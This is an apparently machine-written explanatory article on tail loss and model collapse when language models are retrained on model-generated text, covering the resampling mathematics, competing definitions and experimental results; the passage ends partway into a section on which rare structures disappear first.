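# Tail loss from training on model-generated data, and whether it applies to frontier language models

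## What is tail loss, and why would training on model output cause it?

Tail loss is the disappearance or under-representation of rare content in a machine-learning model trained partly or wholly on an earlier model's output. Rare content might be an uncommon surname, a minor language or a fact found on only a few web pages. Concern about tail loss spread in 2023, when large language models had begun to write a noticeable share of the text on the web. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, and they now also use models to generate training text. Researchers have proved the effect for simple statistical models and reported it in small language models, but whether it occurs in the largest ones is disputed.

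### Language models as probability distributions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible stretch of text. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word: given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, which Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write in this form:

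p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Fitting a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to make the training text as probable as possible. To sample text from the model, a program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Researchers check the fit by computing the test loss, which is the model's average prediction error on held-out real text. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. (This "loss" is unrelated to the one in "tail loss".) Perplexity is the exponential of test loss. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

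Developers train a large model in stages. Pretraining uses a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

Programs seldom sample text from a trained model's raw probabilities. They apply a decoding rule, and most decoding rules favour likely tokens. Temperature rescales the model's scores before they become probabilities. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, say 0.9, while top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Beam search uses no randomness. It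 extends the few most probable partial texts at each step and returns the one that scores best at the end.

A toy model that has four surnames to choose from shows how hard these rules fall on rare items:

| Surname | Model's own probability | At temperature 0.5 | With top-p at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 62% | 80.4% | 67.4% |
| Jones | 30% | 18.8% | 32.6% |
| Pettigrew | 6% | 0.75% | 0 |
| Quennell | 2% | 0.08% | 0 |

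Sampling at temperature 0.5 produces Quennell about 24 times less often than sampling from the model's own probabilities would, and top-p sampling never produces it.

### What counts as the tail

The tail is the content that has low probability in the original data. Each item in it is rare, but together these items make up a large share of text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as approximately following Zipf's law, under which a few items occur very often and most occur rarely. If a vocabulary of a million words followed the law exactly, the thousand most common words would make up 52% of all text. The other 999,000 would make up the remaining 48%, with none having a probability above 0.007%.

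Badhe and colleagues sort the tail into linguistic, cultural, specialist and temporal kinds. Their examples include Amharic and Sepedi, African American Vernacular English, holidays in regions with little presence online, local statutes and rare diseases. One study they review found that open-source models failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases in its cases, even with the relevant symptoms in the prompt. *TailNLG* (2026), a benchmark for writing about rare entities, cites a question-answering test by Sun and colleagues in which accuracy fell steadily as the entities in the questions became less frequent.

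A model can fail to learn or retain rare facts without training on any synthetic data, meaning text or other data produced by a model. Badhe and colleagues explain that during pretraining, a fact's expected contribution to the weight updates is proportional to how often it occurs, and updates from more common material can overwrite what little the model learned from a rare fact. On its own, a gap in a model's knowledge is therefore weak evidence that model output contaminated its training set.

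People also use "tail loss" for three conditions that need separating:

- **Rare knowledge missing from the model.** A user asks directly about a local statute and the answer is wrong under any decoding rule.
- **Rare content missing from the samples.** The model still gives the content some probability, but its text does not contain it, as with Quennell under top-p.
- **Less variety between answers to one prompt.** A hundred requests for a story about a doctor produce nearly the same doctor.

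These can occur separately. A model that names every fictional doctor Smith may still answer correctly when a user asks about the Quennell family. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) announced a study in which chatbots exposed users to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search did. The study measured outputs, and more specific questions might well draw rarer material from the same models. Badhe and colleagues attribute part of the sameness between answers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can push a model towards one generic style of response.

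### How the output of one model becomes a gap in the next

When a model is trained on an earlier model's output, its training data include the text but not the probabilities the text was sampled from. If the samples leave out some content, the next model may not learn it unless other data supply it. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) similarly argues that models trained on generated content forget the tails because that content tends to lack the rare content of the original data.

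A generation is one round of training a model and sampling the next training set from it. A replacement loop trains each model only on its predecessor's samples, while an accumulation loop adds new samples to all the earlier data, including the human data. Developers can also use seeded generation, where a model starts from a human document, question or task and rewrites or answers it, so some of the content comes from outside the model.

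Three separate causes can thin the tail in such a loop, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from running them together.

Sampling drift is the random change in frequencies that occurs because each generation has only a finite sample. A surname with a probability of one in a million is absent from about 37% of random samples of a million names. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, nothing in the loop can bring a missing name back. A larger sample makes this loss less likely.

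Decoding bias is the systematic narrowing of a model's output by sampling rules that favour likely words. A larger sample does not help, since top-p at 0.9 would exclude the name Quennell however many names the model generated. Xie and Hu describe how, in a recursive loop, low temperatures and very small values of top-p prune tail events from the generated text, which then becomes the next training set.

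Selection is the systematic change that results when a filter, a judge or a reward keeps some outputs and drops others. A quality filter that scores dialect spelling as an error will remove dialect. A filter written to keep dialect would do the opposite, so the direction of the change depends on what the selection favors.

### Early collapse and late collapse

The worry in its present form dates from *The Curse of Recursion*, a May 2023 preprint by Ilia Shumailov and five colleagues. They used music to explain the idea in *Will GPT models choke on their own exhaust?*, a post introducing the preprint on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. A model trained on Mozart produces music that resembles Mozart's but lacks the sparkle, which they called Salieri. They then asked what the fifth or sixth generation would sound like if each new model were trained on the previous one's output.

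*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in July 2024, made the idea famous. In it, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues claimed that indiscriminate use of model-generated content in training causes irreversible defects, in which the tails of the original distribution disappear. They called this process model collapse and divided it into two stages. In early model collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails. In late model collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much lower variance, a measure of spread that for text roughly means variety. They argued that the early stage matters socially because low-probability events are often important to marginalised groups.

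Shumailov and colleagues traced collapse to three errors that compound over the generations. The main one is statistical approximation error, which comes from having a finite number of samples and vanishes as that number grows. It causes sampling drift. Functional expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, such as a bias in the training algorithm. They do not list decoding rules or filters as sources of error. This matters because the paper's proofs concern simple distributions under replacement, while its experiment on a small language model generated text with beam search, which is a decoding rule.

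### Eight definitions of model collapse

Other groups used the term with different meanings. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions in use, which they grouped into three families. Several are based on population risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution of real data. Test loss is an estimate of population risk.

| Family | Definition | What has to happen |
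|---|---|---|
| Test loss gets worse | 1. Catastrophic increase of population risk | Error rises fast and far, often with no stated threshold |
| | 2. Any increase of population risk | Error is higher than with real data alone, by any amount |
| | 3. Asymptotically diverging population risk | Error grows without limit over the generations |
| The distribution changes shape | 4. Collapsing variance | Variety shrinks towards zero |
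| | 6. Disappearing or entangled modes | Whole clusters of the data vanish or blur together |
| | 7. Disappearance of real tail data | Rare cases go missing while common ones survive |
| | 8. Appearance of hallucinated data | The model produces content outside the original distribution |
| Extra data are worth less | 5. Change in scaling law | Error falls with added data differently than it does on real data |

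The same evidence can count as model collapse under one of these definitions and not under another, and Schaeffer and colleagues give an example. In 2023 Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator, StyleGAN2, in a loop with synthetic data. Its Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images lie from real ones, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this model collapse, which is correct under Definition 2 because the error rose. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, which is correct under Definition 3 because the error stopped rising. The score is an aggregate over all the images, so it doesn't show whether rare kinds of image had vanished, which is the criterion in Definition 7.

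Linear regression gives a cleaner case because the outcome can be proved. Schaeffer and colleagues study a model that repeatedly generates new labels for its own training data and refits. If the data accumulate, the test error rises and then levels off at π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first model. This is collapse under Definition 2 but not under Definition 3. If each generation's data instead replace the last, the error grows without limit. This is collapse under Definition 3 but not under Definition 4, because the variance does not vanish.

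Papers since then have not settled on one definition. *Context Collapse* (2026) adopts two of the eight, diverging population risk and collapsing variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes another, in which the probability that the fitted parameters end up at least some fixed distance from the true ones tends to 1. The case for this definition is that a developer goes through a long sequence of training runs only once. Population risk averages over many hypothetical sequences, so it offers little guidance about that one outcome.

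Tail loss concerns two of the definitions, the seventh (disappearing tails) and the fourth (shrinking variance). They overlap because a distribution whose variance goes to zero also loses its tail. But a model can lose part of its tail, such as thousands of rare surnames, and still produce varied text. Definition 5 is related to both, because synthetic data can change the scaling law by cutting off the tail. *SynthSentry* (2026), a method for detecting synthetic text in training sets, summarises earlier work on scaling laws as finding that the power-law tail is truncated, not thinned evenly.

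### Why average test loss can miss it

Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk from tail risk, the expected loss on low-probability data alone, and point out that tail risk can worsen while population risk holds steady. Suppose that 1% of real text belongs to the tail, and that a model has an average loss of 3.0 on common text and 6.0 on the tail. Its overall loss is 3.03, a perplexity of 20.7. If the next model does slightly better on common text, at 2.98, and much worse on the tail, at 8.0, its overall loss is still 3.03. A researcher who tracks only the average would report no change, even though perplexity on the tail has risen from about 400 to nearly 3,000.

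Variety shrinks in a similar way in real training runs. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, retrained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own output for ten generations, starting from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity on validation text, the standard measure, improved from 30.9 to 25.2 over the first three generations. Meanwhile, the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely they spread over possible next tokens, fell from 3.48 to 2.12. Perplexity worsened only afterward, reaching 50.1 in the fourth generation and 208 in the tenth. Entropy doesn't measure which rare words or facts went missing, so the result is more direct evidence of shrinking variance than of lost tails.

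Schaeffer and colleagues made the same distinction in their forecast. They argued that population risk will neither rise catastrophically nor diverge as long as synthetic data accumulate alongside real data, and they called the popular prediction that future models will be useless unrealistic. They still expected that real tail data and modes will be lost, but said it is unclear how many and how quickly, partly because the theory is incomplete. The results that favour accumulating data over replacing it concern population risk, and they knew of no work connecting the other definitions of model collapse to how data accumulate over time.

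## Why does refitting to one's own samples erase tails and shrink variance?

Sampling drift is the only cause of tail loss that simple mathematics can describe exactly. In their *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues worked through the mathematics for a list of items, each with its own probability, and for the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Both cases are replacement loops with no decoding rule or filter. In the bell-curve case, if the original data are also Gaussian, any loss is due to chance.

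### Counting, sampling and counting again

Suppose a model is just a table of surnames and their probabilities. In each generation, a program draws M names at random from the table, and the proportions in that sample become the next table. If the name Quennell comes up 3 times in 100 draws, its new probability is 3%.

A single draw misses a name of probability q with probability 1 − q. The M draws are independent, so the whole sample misses it with probability

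(1 − q)^M

For small q this is close to e^(−Mq), so it depends almost entirely on Mq, the expected number of times the name appears. The chance of absence is 37% with one expected appearance, 5% with three and about 1 in 22,000 with ten. A missed name has a probability of zero in the new table, so the loss is permanent.

Refitting by counting is unbiased, meaning that a name's new probability, averaged over all possible samples, equals its old one. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis of a simple next-token model on this fact, so the only error in that model comes from finite samples.

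Unlike top-p sampling, sampling drift keeps the tail's total probability about the same on average, but concentrates it in far fewer items. Suppose that 10,000 rare surnames each have a probability of one in ten million, for a combined 0.1% of all names, and that the sample size M is one million. About 950 of these surnames appear in the sample, and each now has a probability of at least one in a million, ten times its true value. The other 9,050 drop to zero. The combined share of the rare surnames is still 0.1% on average.

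Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this differently in a supplementary figure to the *Nature* paper. They remove every state with a probability below 1/M, which makes two distributions with very different tails look the same. This simplifies random sampling, in which some of the rare states would still be drawn. But it shows that the loss is permanent, because nobody could tell from the sample alone which of the two original distributions it came from.

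### Diversity falls by a factor of 1 − 1/M

A standard measure of diversity is the probability that two independent draws from the table give different names. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities:

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

For the toy table of four surnames, from Smith at 62% down to Quennell at 2%, D is 0.52.

Now refit once and make two draws from the new table. Each draw amounts to picking one of the M names in the sample. With probability 1/M both draws pick the very same entry, and then they must match. Otherwise they pick two separate entries, which were themselves independent draws from the old table and so differ with the old probability D. The expected diversity after one generation is therefore (1 − 1/M) × D, and after t generations it is

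D × (1 − 1/M)^t

With M = 100, the surname table's expected diversity halves after 69 generations and falls to 0.19 after 100. Seddik and colleagues prove the same formula for next-token probabilities after a fixed context.

Diversity in this sense depends very little on the tail. If Quennell disappeared and the other three names took up its share, D would fall only from 0.52 to 0.50. So rare names can disappear quickly while D declines slowly.

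The decline ends at zero because the loop can enter states it cannot leave. If all M draws happen to be Smith, the next table gives Smith 100%, and every later sample consists only of Smiths. This is an absorbing state, and there is one for each name. From any other table, the loop has some chance of reaching an absorbing state, so it eventually reaches one with probability 1.

A name's chance of being the survivor follows from unbiasedness. Its expected probability stays at q, but its actual probability ends at either 1 or 0. For those outcomes to average q, the name must end at 1 with probability q and at 0 with probability 1 − q. Quennell therefore has a 98% chance of eventual loss, and even Smith has a 38% chance. Common names can be lost too, but rare names are likely to be lost sooner.

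Shumailov and colleagues extend the argument to any model that runs on a computer. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model has a finite number of possible settings. They argue that if one of these settings produces a single fixed output, the loop must eventually reach such a setting. That may be right, but the argument doesn't establish how many generations this takes, and a collapse that takes a billion generations would not matter in practice.

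### The same process in genetics

Biologists have studied this loop for nearly a century as the Wright–Fisher model. In the model, each generation of a fixed-size population replaces the one before, and each new member copies a gene variant from a randomly chosen parent. The variants' frequencies rise and fall by chance, a process called genetic drift, until one variant has taken over. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, point out that a language model retrained on its own text does the same thing, with words in place of gene variants and the size of the generated corpus in place of the population size.

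The Wright–Fisher model leaves out mutation, which would bring in new variants, and natural selection, which would favour some over others. Yoon and colleagues needed selection to explain what happened to image generators retrained on their own pictures. In their model, a cut-off removes the extremes of some measurable trait in every generation. The trait's average then moves steadily in one direction while its variance stabilises. Drift, by contrast, has no preferred direction.

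### The bell curve narrows

In the Gaussian case, the model consists of two numbers, a mean and a variance. A program draws M values from the bell curve, computes their mean and variance, and uses these to define the next curve. Shumailov and colleagues use the unbiased variance estimate, which divides the summed squared deviations by M − 1 instead of M.

The variance estimate is unbiased, so the expected variance is the same in every generation, but in almost any single run the variance goes to zero because the errors multiply. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1 and, for M = 100, typically differs from 1 by about 14%. A 14% increase followed by a 14% decrease multiplies the variance by 1.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.98, which lowers it by about 1% per generation.

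The exact version uses logarithms. The random factor follows a chi-squared distribution divided by its M − 1 degrees of freedom, and its logarithm averages about −1/(M − 1). The typical variance after t generations is therefore about

σ² × e^(−t/(M − 1))

where σ² is the original variance. For M = 100 it halves after about 69 generations. For M = 1,000,000 it takes about 693,000.

If the variance of a normal distribution halves and its mean stays the same, the share of values more than three original standard deviations from the mean falls from 0.27% to about 0.002%, a drop of more than a hundredfold.

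The average variance stays constant because a few runs end up with very large variances while most shrink. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* simulated the loop 10,000 times with M = 100, an original variance of 1 and a known mean. After 100 generations, about 10% of the runs had a variance below 0.05. After 500, more than 70% did, and the largest variance exceeded 10,000. The error averaged over the runs would grow without limit, even though most of the individual models would each produce nearly identical values.

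Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, turned this into a guarantee. They proved that the probability of the standard deviation still exceeding some small value ε after t generations is at most

(σ/ε) × e^(−t/(4M − 1))

The time to collapse thus grows in proportion to M. With M = 100, the formula gives at least a 95% probability that the standard deviation has fallen below a tenth of its original value after about 2,100 generations. A typical run gets there in about 460, so the bound is loose, and the paper leaves the exact time as an open problem. The paper also obtains nearly the same rate for a mixture of two bell curves under an approximate fitting rule.

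The maximum-likelihood estimate divides by M instead of M − 1, so the expected variance shrinks too. It is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each generation, the same factor as for diversity in the surname table. The typical variance falls about twice as fast as the expected variance, halving after about 34 generations when M = 100.

### The distance grows because the mean wanders

According to the theorem in the *Nature* paper, as the generations go on, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 and the expected distance between the current bell curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growing distance does not measure the lost tails.

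The distance in question is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which for two one-dimensional bell curves is the sum of two terms:

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Each refit moves the mean by a random error whose variance is the current variance divided by M. These errors don't tend to cancel, so the expected squared displacement after t generations is t × σ²/M, which grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues mark the term for the standard deviations as tending to zero, but in nearly every run it tends to σ², because the standard deviation shrinks from σ to zero. Their argument still holds, since it only needs the term's average to stay bounded, and that average never exceeds 2σ². The distance diverges because the mean keeps moving. The tails do vanish in this loop, but losing all of them would add only a fixed amount to the distance.

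Suresh and colleagues note that the mean always settles in any single run, because its steps get smaller as the variance shrinks. It typically settles roughly one original standard deviation from where it began. For large M, increasing the sample size delays this but hardly changes the distance. The expected distance grows without limit because of rare runs in which the variance became very large and the mean moved a long way.

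Samples pooled from many separate runs show no narrowing. The supplement by Shumailov and colleagues gives their variance as approximately σ² × (1 + t/M), which increases with t because it combines the spread within each curve with the scatter of the means across runs. This is one reason statements that variance "shrinks" or "diverges" under recursive training can both be correct.

### How long total collapse takes

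Collapse with probability 1 could take ten generations or ten trillion. For the discrete case, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the expected number of generations before a single item remains is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the outcomes, and for N equally likely outcomes it is the logarithm of N. With public text at around a quadrillion tokens, the researchers estimated that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

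The genetic version of the problem provides a check. Each entry in the current sample is a copy of one in the previous sample, so we can trace its ancestors back. When j separate lines of ancestry remain, there are j(j − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1/M chance of meeting in the same ancestor at each step back. The expected wait until some pair meets is therefore about 2M/(j(j − 1)) generations. Adding up the waits from j = M down to j = 2 gives 2M × (1 − 1/M), or just under 2M. This is the approximate expected number of generations until all the entries descend from a single one and are therefore identical.

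Total collapse takes at most about 2M generations on average, however many different outcomes there are at the start. For two outcomes, the formula from Schaeffer and colleagues has the right form, since geneticists also get 2M times the entropy, which is about 1.39M when the two are equally likely. For more outcomes, it overestimates the time. Going from 2 to 50,000 equally likely outcomes raises the entropy nearly sixteenfold but the expected time by less than 50%. Schaeffer and colleagues report that simulations confirmed their formula, which is hard to reconcile with the 2M bound unless the simulations used a small number of outcomes.

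Seddik and colleagues reached compatible results with a different method. They proved that the expected time is between order M and order M², and in their simulations, with M up to 400, it grew roughly in proportion to M. For equally likely outcomes, their lower bound is exactly M, so the expected time must be between M and about 2M.

Even with the correction, the alarming version of the claim fails if M is a quadrillion, because collapse would take about two quadrillion generations and no one will train that many models. But a language model has a separate distribution over next tokens for each context, so M should be counted per context. Seddik and colleagues observe that when contexts are numerous there are few samples for each one, so collapse within a single context should come fairly quickly. Suppose that the name of a certain village followed by "was founded in" occurs five times in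 the whole corpus. In their model every context has its own table, so M is 5 and the answers settle on one year, right or wrong, within about ten generations on average. Neural networks share what they learn between contexts and do not behave quite like this, but the example shows that a quadrillion tokens in total doesn't guarantee that any particular fact will survive.

### The tail goes much sooner

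If the worry is about rare content, the relevant time is when an individual item disappears, rather than when total collapse occurs. Suresh and colleagues calculated how long an item lasts. Suppose an item occurs k times in the original data and M is far larger than k. Each of the k copies leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, one on average, and has a probability of e^(−1), or 37%, of leaving none.

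The probability x that a single copy has no descendants left is 0.37 after one generation. Each further generation replaces x with e^(−(1 − x)), because a copy's line dies out if all the lines of its immediate descendants do. After 20 generations, x is 0.912. An item that began with ten copies is gone only if all ten lines have died out, which has a probability of 0.912^10, or 40%, so it has about a 60% chance of surviving 20 generations.

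| Copies in the original data | Survives 1 generation | 20 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 9% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 60% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 99.99% | 86% | 18% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |

An item with k copies has roughly a one in seven chance of disappearing by generation k, and an even chance by around generation 3k. These figures don't depend on M as long as M is large. A name that appears once has a 37% chance of vanishing at the first refit, whether the corpus has a million words or a quadrillion.

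The time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred. Suresh and colleagues stress that a model would therefore need a very large number of generations to lose frequent words and phrases. For the same reason, it would lose content that occurred only a few times after roughly a few generations.

If a vocabulary of a million distinct words follows Zipf's law exactly and each generation redraws 100 million words, the rarest word is expected to appear about seven times in the first sample, and the first refit loses only about a hundred words. But after 20 generations about 260,000 words are gone, which made up under 3% of the original text. After 100 generations about 660,000 are gone, which made up about 11%. Over the same 100 generations, the standard diversity measure D falls by only one part in a million, and total collapse is still up to 200 million generations away.

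The theory covers a list of single words, but it seems to extend somewhat further. Suresh and colleagues fitted n-gram models, which predict a word by counting what followed the previous few words, to WikiText-2, then repeatedly refitted them to their own output, using a million tokens per generation. Their bounds on the number of distinct tokens remaining closely matched the simulations, even for models that used longer contexts than the theory covers.

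### Larger samples in every generation

Since the damage comes from finite samples, more samples should reduce it, and the question is how many more. The supplement by Shumailov and colleagues gives the expected distance from the original bell curve, while it is still small, as

1.5 × σ² × (1/M₀ + 1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + …)

with one term for each generation's sample size. Two thirds of this comes from the wandering mean and one third from errors in the standard deviation. If M is constant the sum grows for ever. It stays finite only if the sample size increases faster than in proportion to the number of generations. Even then the distance doesn't return to zero, because the errors already made remain.

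*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* generalises this condition to a broad class of models by treating the fitted parameters as taking a random walk, with the sample size setting the length of each step. For estimating the mean of a bell curve with a variance of 1, the expected squared error after 1,000 generations depends on the schedule as follows:

| Sample size in generation t | Error after 1,000 generations |
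|---|---|
| M, constant | 1,000/M |
| M × t | about 8.5/M |
| M × t² | about 2.6/M |
| M × 2^t | 2/M |

If the sample size grows in proportion to the generation number t, error accumulates much more slowly but still without limit. If it grows as t^(1+s), for any s above zero, the total error is bounded. This takes a lot of data, since a quadratic schedule needs a hundred times the original sample by the tenth generation.

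Those figures assume an unbiased refit. If each refit also pushes the estimate slightly in a fixed direction, the errors add up instead of partly cancelling, so over many generations a small bias does more damage than random noise of the same size. In the paper's example, the push is proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. The model then stays near the truth only if the sample grows faster than t². If the sample grows at t² or slower, the model drifts away with probability approaching 1. The supplement by Shumailov and colleagues also considers a learner that makes its own errors in fitting the mean, and finds that these errors add a separate term in each generation. A larger sample doesn't reduce that term unless it also makes the learner more accurate.

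Increasing the sample size each generation also protects rare items. If the sample doubles every generation, each copy of an item leaves two copies on average instead of one. By the counting argument, an item with a single copy then has about an 80% chance of surviving indefinitely, compared with essentially no chance when the sample size is constant.

### What the argument assumes

Apart from the schedules with growing samples, these results all depend on the same six conditions:

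1. Each model learns only from samples of its own predecessor. After the start, no human data and no other model's output enters the loop.
2. Each generation's samples replace the earlier data, so nothing remains from which a later model could recover a lost item.
3. The draws are independent of one another and come from the model alone. No prompt, document or task determines what a sample is about.
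4. The sample size M is the same in every generation.
5. Refitting is exact. The new model reproduces the proportions in the sample, or its mean and variance, and in the discrete case it gives a probability of zero to anything the sample lacks.
6. Nothing selects among the outputs. Samples follow the model's own probabilities with no decoding rule, and all of them go into the next training set.

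## What happened when language models were retrained on their own text?

Since 2023, several groups have repeatedly retrained language models on model-generated text, which usually replaced the human training data or made up much of it. Their results don't directly test the resampling mathematics, because neural networks aren't fitted by counting and most of the groups sampled with a decoding rule. Some groups tracked average error on real text and others tracked variety, but few looked at rare content.

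### The *Nature* experiment

Shumailov and colleagues started from OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights that Meta had already pretrained. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, which contains about two million words of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on this real text lowered the model's mean perplexity on the task from 115 to 34.

To build the next training set, they cut the original text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, using five-way beam search. Doing this for the whole text produced a synthetic set of the same size, and a model with no error would have reproduced WikiText-2 exactly. They trained the next model on the synthetic set and repeated the process for nine generations, always using the original text as prompts. In the main version, none of that text stayed in the later training sets. They ran the whole sequence five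 times with different random seeds.

The researchers put the resulting increase in perplexity at 20 to 28 points, which would leave the later models between about 54 and 62. These models were much worse than the model trained on real text but still far better than the model before fine-tuning. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) re-analyzes the published curves and describes a sharp rise in perplexity within one generation, followed by a plateau. Schaeffer and colleagues also read the result as a loss that rises and then levels off. On that reading, the models collapsed in the sense that their error increased, not that it grew without limit. Nine generations are too few to rule out a later rise.

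In a second version, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation and trained for ten epochs (passes through the training set) instead of five. Performance fell only slightly, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real data because the number of epochs changed too. Experiments in *Collapse or Thrive*, some of them on fine-tuned language models, also suggest that developers can contain the damage through how they use real and synthetic data.

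To study what the models were writing, which perplexity on test text doesn't measure, Shumailov and colleagues scored each generated sequence with the first model, the one trained on real text. Over the generations, more and more sequences had low perplexity, meaning that the first model gave them a high probability. A new tail also grew at high perplexity, made up of sequences that the first model would practically never have produced.

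The pile-up is what tail loss should look like, since likely text replaces unusual text, but beam search would push the samples in this direction even with unlimited data. The new tail consists of errors, which the resampling argument can't explain. Refitting a surname table by counting can remove names but never add them. A neural network, however, can learn its training data imperfectly and produce text that was in neither the human data nor the previous generation's samples, and the next model then learns from those mistakes.

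One of the published examples begins with a passage about who designed English parish churches. The first model continues with a confused but relevant account of revival architecture. By the fifth generation, the continuation is a list of languages, and by the ninth it is a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. This output fits both ends of the plot because its repeated phrases are easy to predict, while its subject, which has no Wikipedia article, is hard to predict.

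Because language models often repeat themselves, the researchers tested whether repetition was causing the collapse. They applied a repetition penalty of 2.0, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The models avoided repeats by choosing less probable continuations, the next models learned from this worse text, and perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain the damage. The test doesn't rule out decoding as a cause, because a repetition penalty is itself a decoding rule that distorts the samples.

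The experiment measured average error and how probable the samples were, but not which rare words, names or facts from the original text disappeared.

### Variety in wording, grammar and meaning

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured variety directly. They used OPT-350M, a larger model in the same family, and ran six generations on each of three tasks: summarising news articles, completing the abstracts of scientific papers and writing stories from short prompts. In every generation they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model, using only the previous model's output. The losses were greatest for stories, which they sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p at 0.9:

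| Stories | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words, as a share of all words | 2.23% | 0.84% | 0.61% |
| Distinct three-word sequences, as a share of all | 70.6% | 44.2% | 38.6% |
| Variety of sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Variety of meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

The generation 1 model was trained only on human stories, so training on synthetic text can't explain its losses. About 86% of the total fall in distinct words had occurred by generation 1, and this part came from the ordinary gap between human writing and what a small model writes under these decoding rules. By contrast, only about a fifth of the fall in variety of sentence structure occurred in generation 1, and the rest came during retraining on model-generated text. Variety of meaning hardly changed, although the researchers noticed that sentences fitted together less well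 over the generations.

Perplexity again didn't reveal the problem, as it fell from 14.1 to 2.7 over the same six generations. Guo, Shang and colleagues suggest that the models were overfitting to synthetic text and losing the tail of the original distribution. But the study measured variety across all the text, which doesn't show whether rare words disappeared first.

In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a model from scratch in every generation, which removes the influence of earlier pretraining. To make this practical, they used a tiny model with 10.6 million weights and an artificial language of logic expressions such as "not (True and False)". The original data were 10,000 different expressions that all evaluated to True. They ran the loop for 50 generations, sampling 10,000 expressions each time at a temperature of 0.8.

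When each generation's samples replaced the previous data, the share of expressions that evaluated to True dropped by about 20% in the first sample, then rose until every expression was True by the sixth generation. The loop amplified whichever kind of expression was already in the majority, so this rise doesn't mean the model was getting better at logic. When the starting expressions were all False, the samples ended up entirely False. Five runs started from an even mixture. Over ten generations, one quickly shifted to all True, one quickly shifted to all False, one drifted slowly towards True and two stayed balanced.

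Meanwhile, the model's output became less varied until it produced only one expression. The average number of edits needed to turn one expression into another fell steeply from the start. The number of distinct expressions stayed stable at first, then dropped to about 400 by generation 15, fewer than 10 by generation 21 and one by generation 39. Sampling drift alone would take about 20,000 generations to reduce 10,000 different expressions to one, so a much stronger effect must have caused the decline.

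In some experiments, how researchers run the retraining loop matters as much as the data. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared two loops, each run for 50 generations on 1,000 short passages of technical text. In the first, every generation started from the same base model. In the second, each generation continued training the previous generation's model. The researchers converted the outputs into embeddings, lists of 384 numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and tracked how much of the embedding space the outputs filled, using a logarithm of volume. This measure fell by 151 in the first loop and by 1,537 in the second. Spread over the 384 dimensions, that means the typical variance fell by about a third in the first loop and by about 98% in the second.

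Many of the other experiments, including those of Guo, Shang and colleagues, restart from a pretrained base model in every generation. This reintroduces the human text the base learned from, so these experiments may understate the loss that occurs when a model keeps training on its own output. An unintended effect of the software can instead exaggerate the loss. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced a very rapid loss of phrase variety in several small models to reusing one random seed for every request in every generation.

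### Which rare structures disappeared first

The most direct evidence about the tail comes from *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). The paper draws on iterated learning, a theory from linguistics about chains of people who each learn a language from the previous person's output. In laboratory versions of these chains, irregular and unpredictable features tend to disappear. Guo, Wu and Yiu tested whether the same happens with language models.

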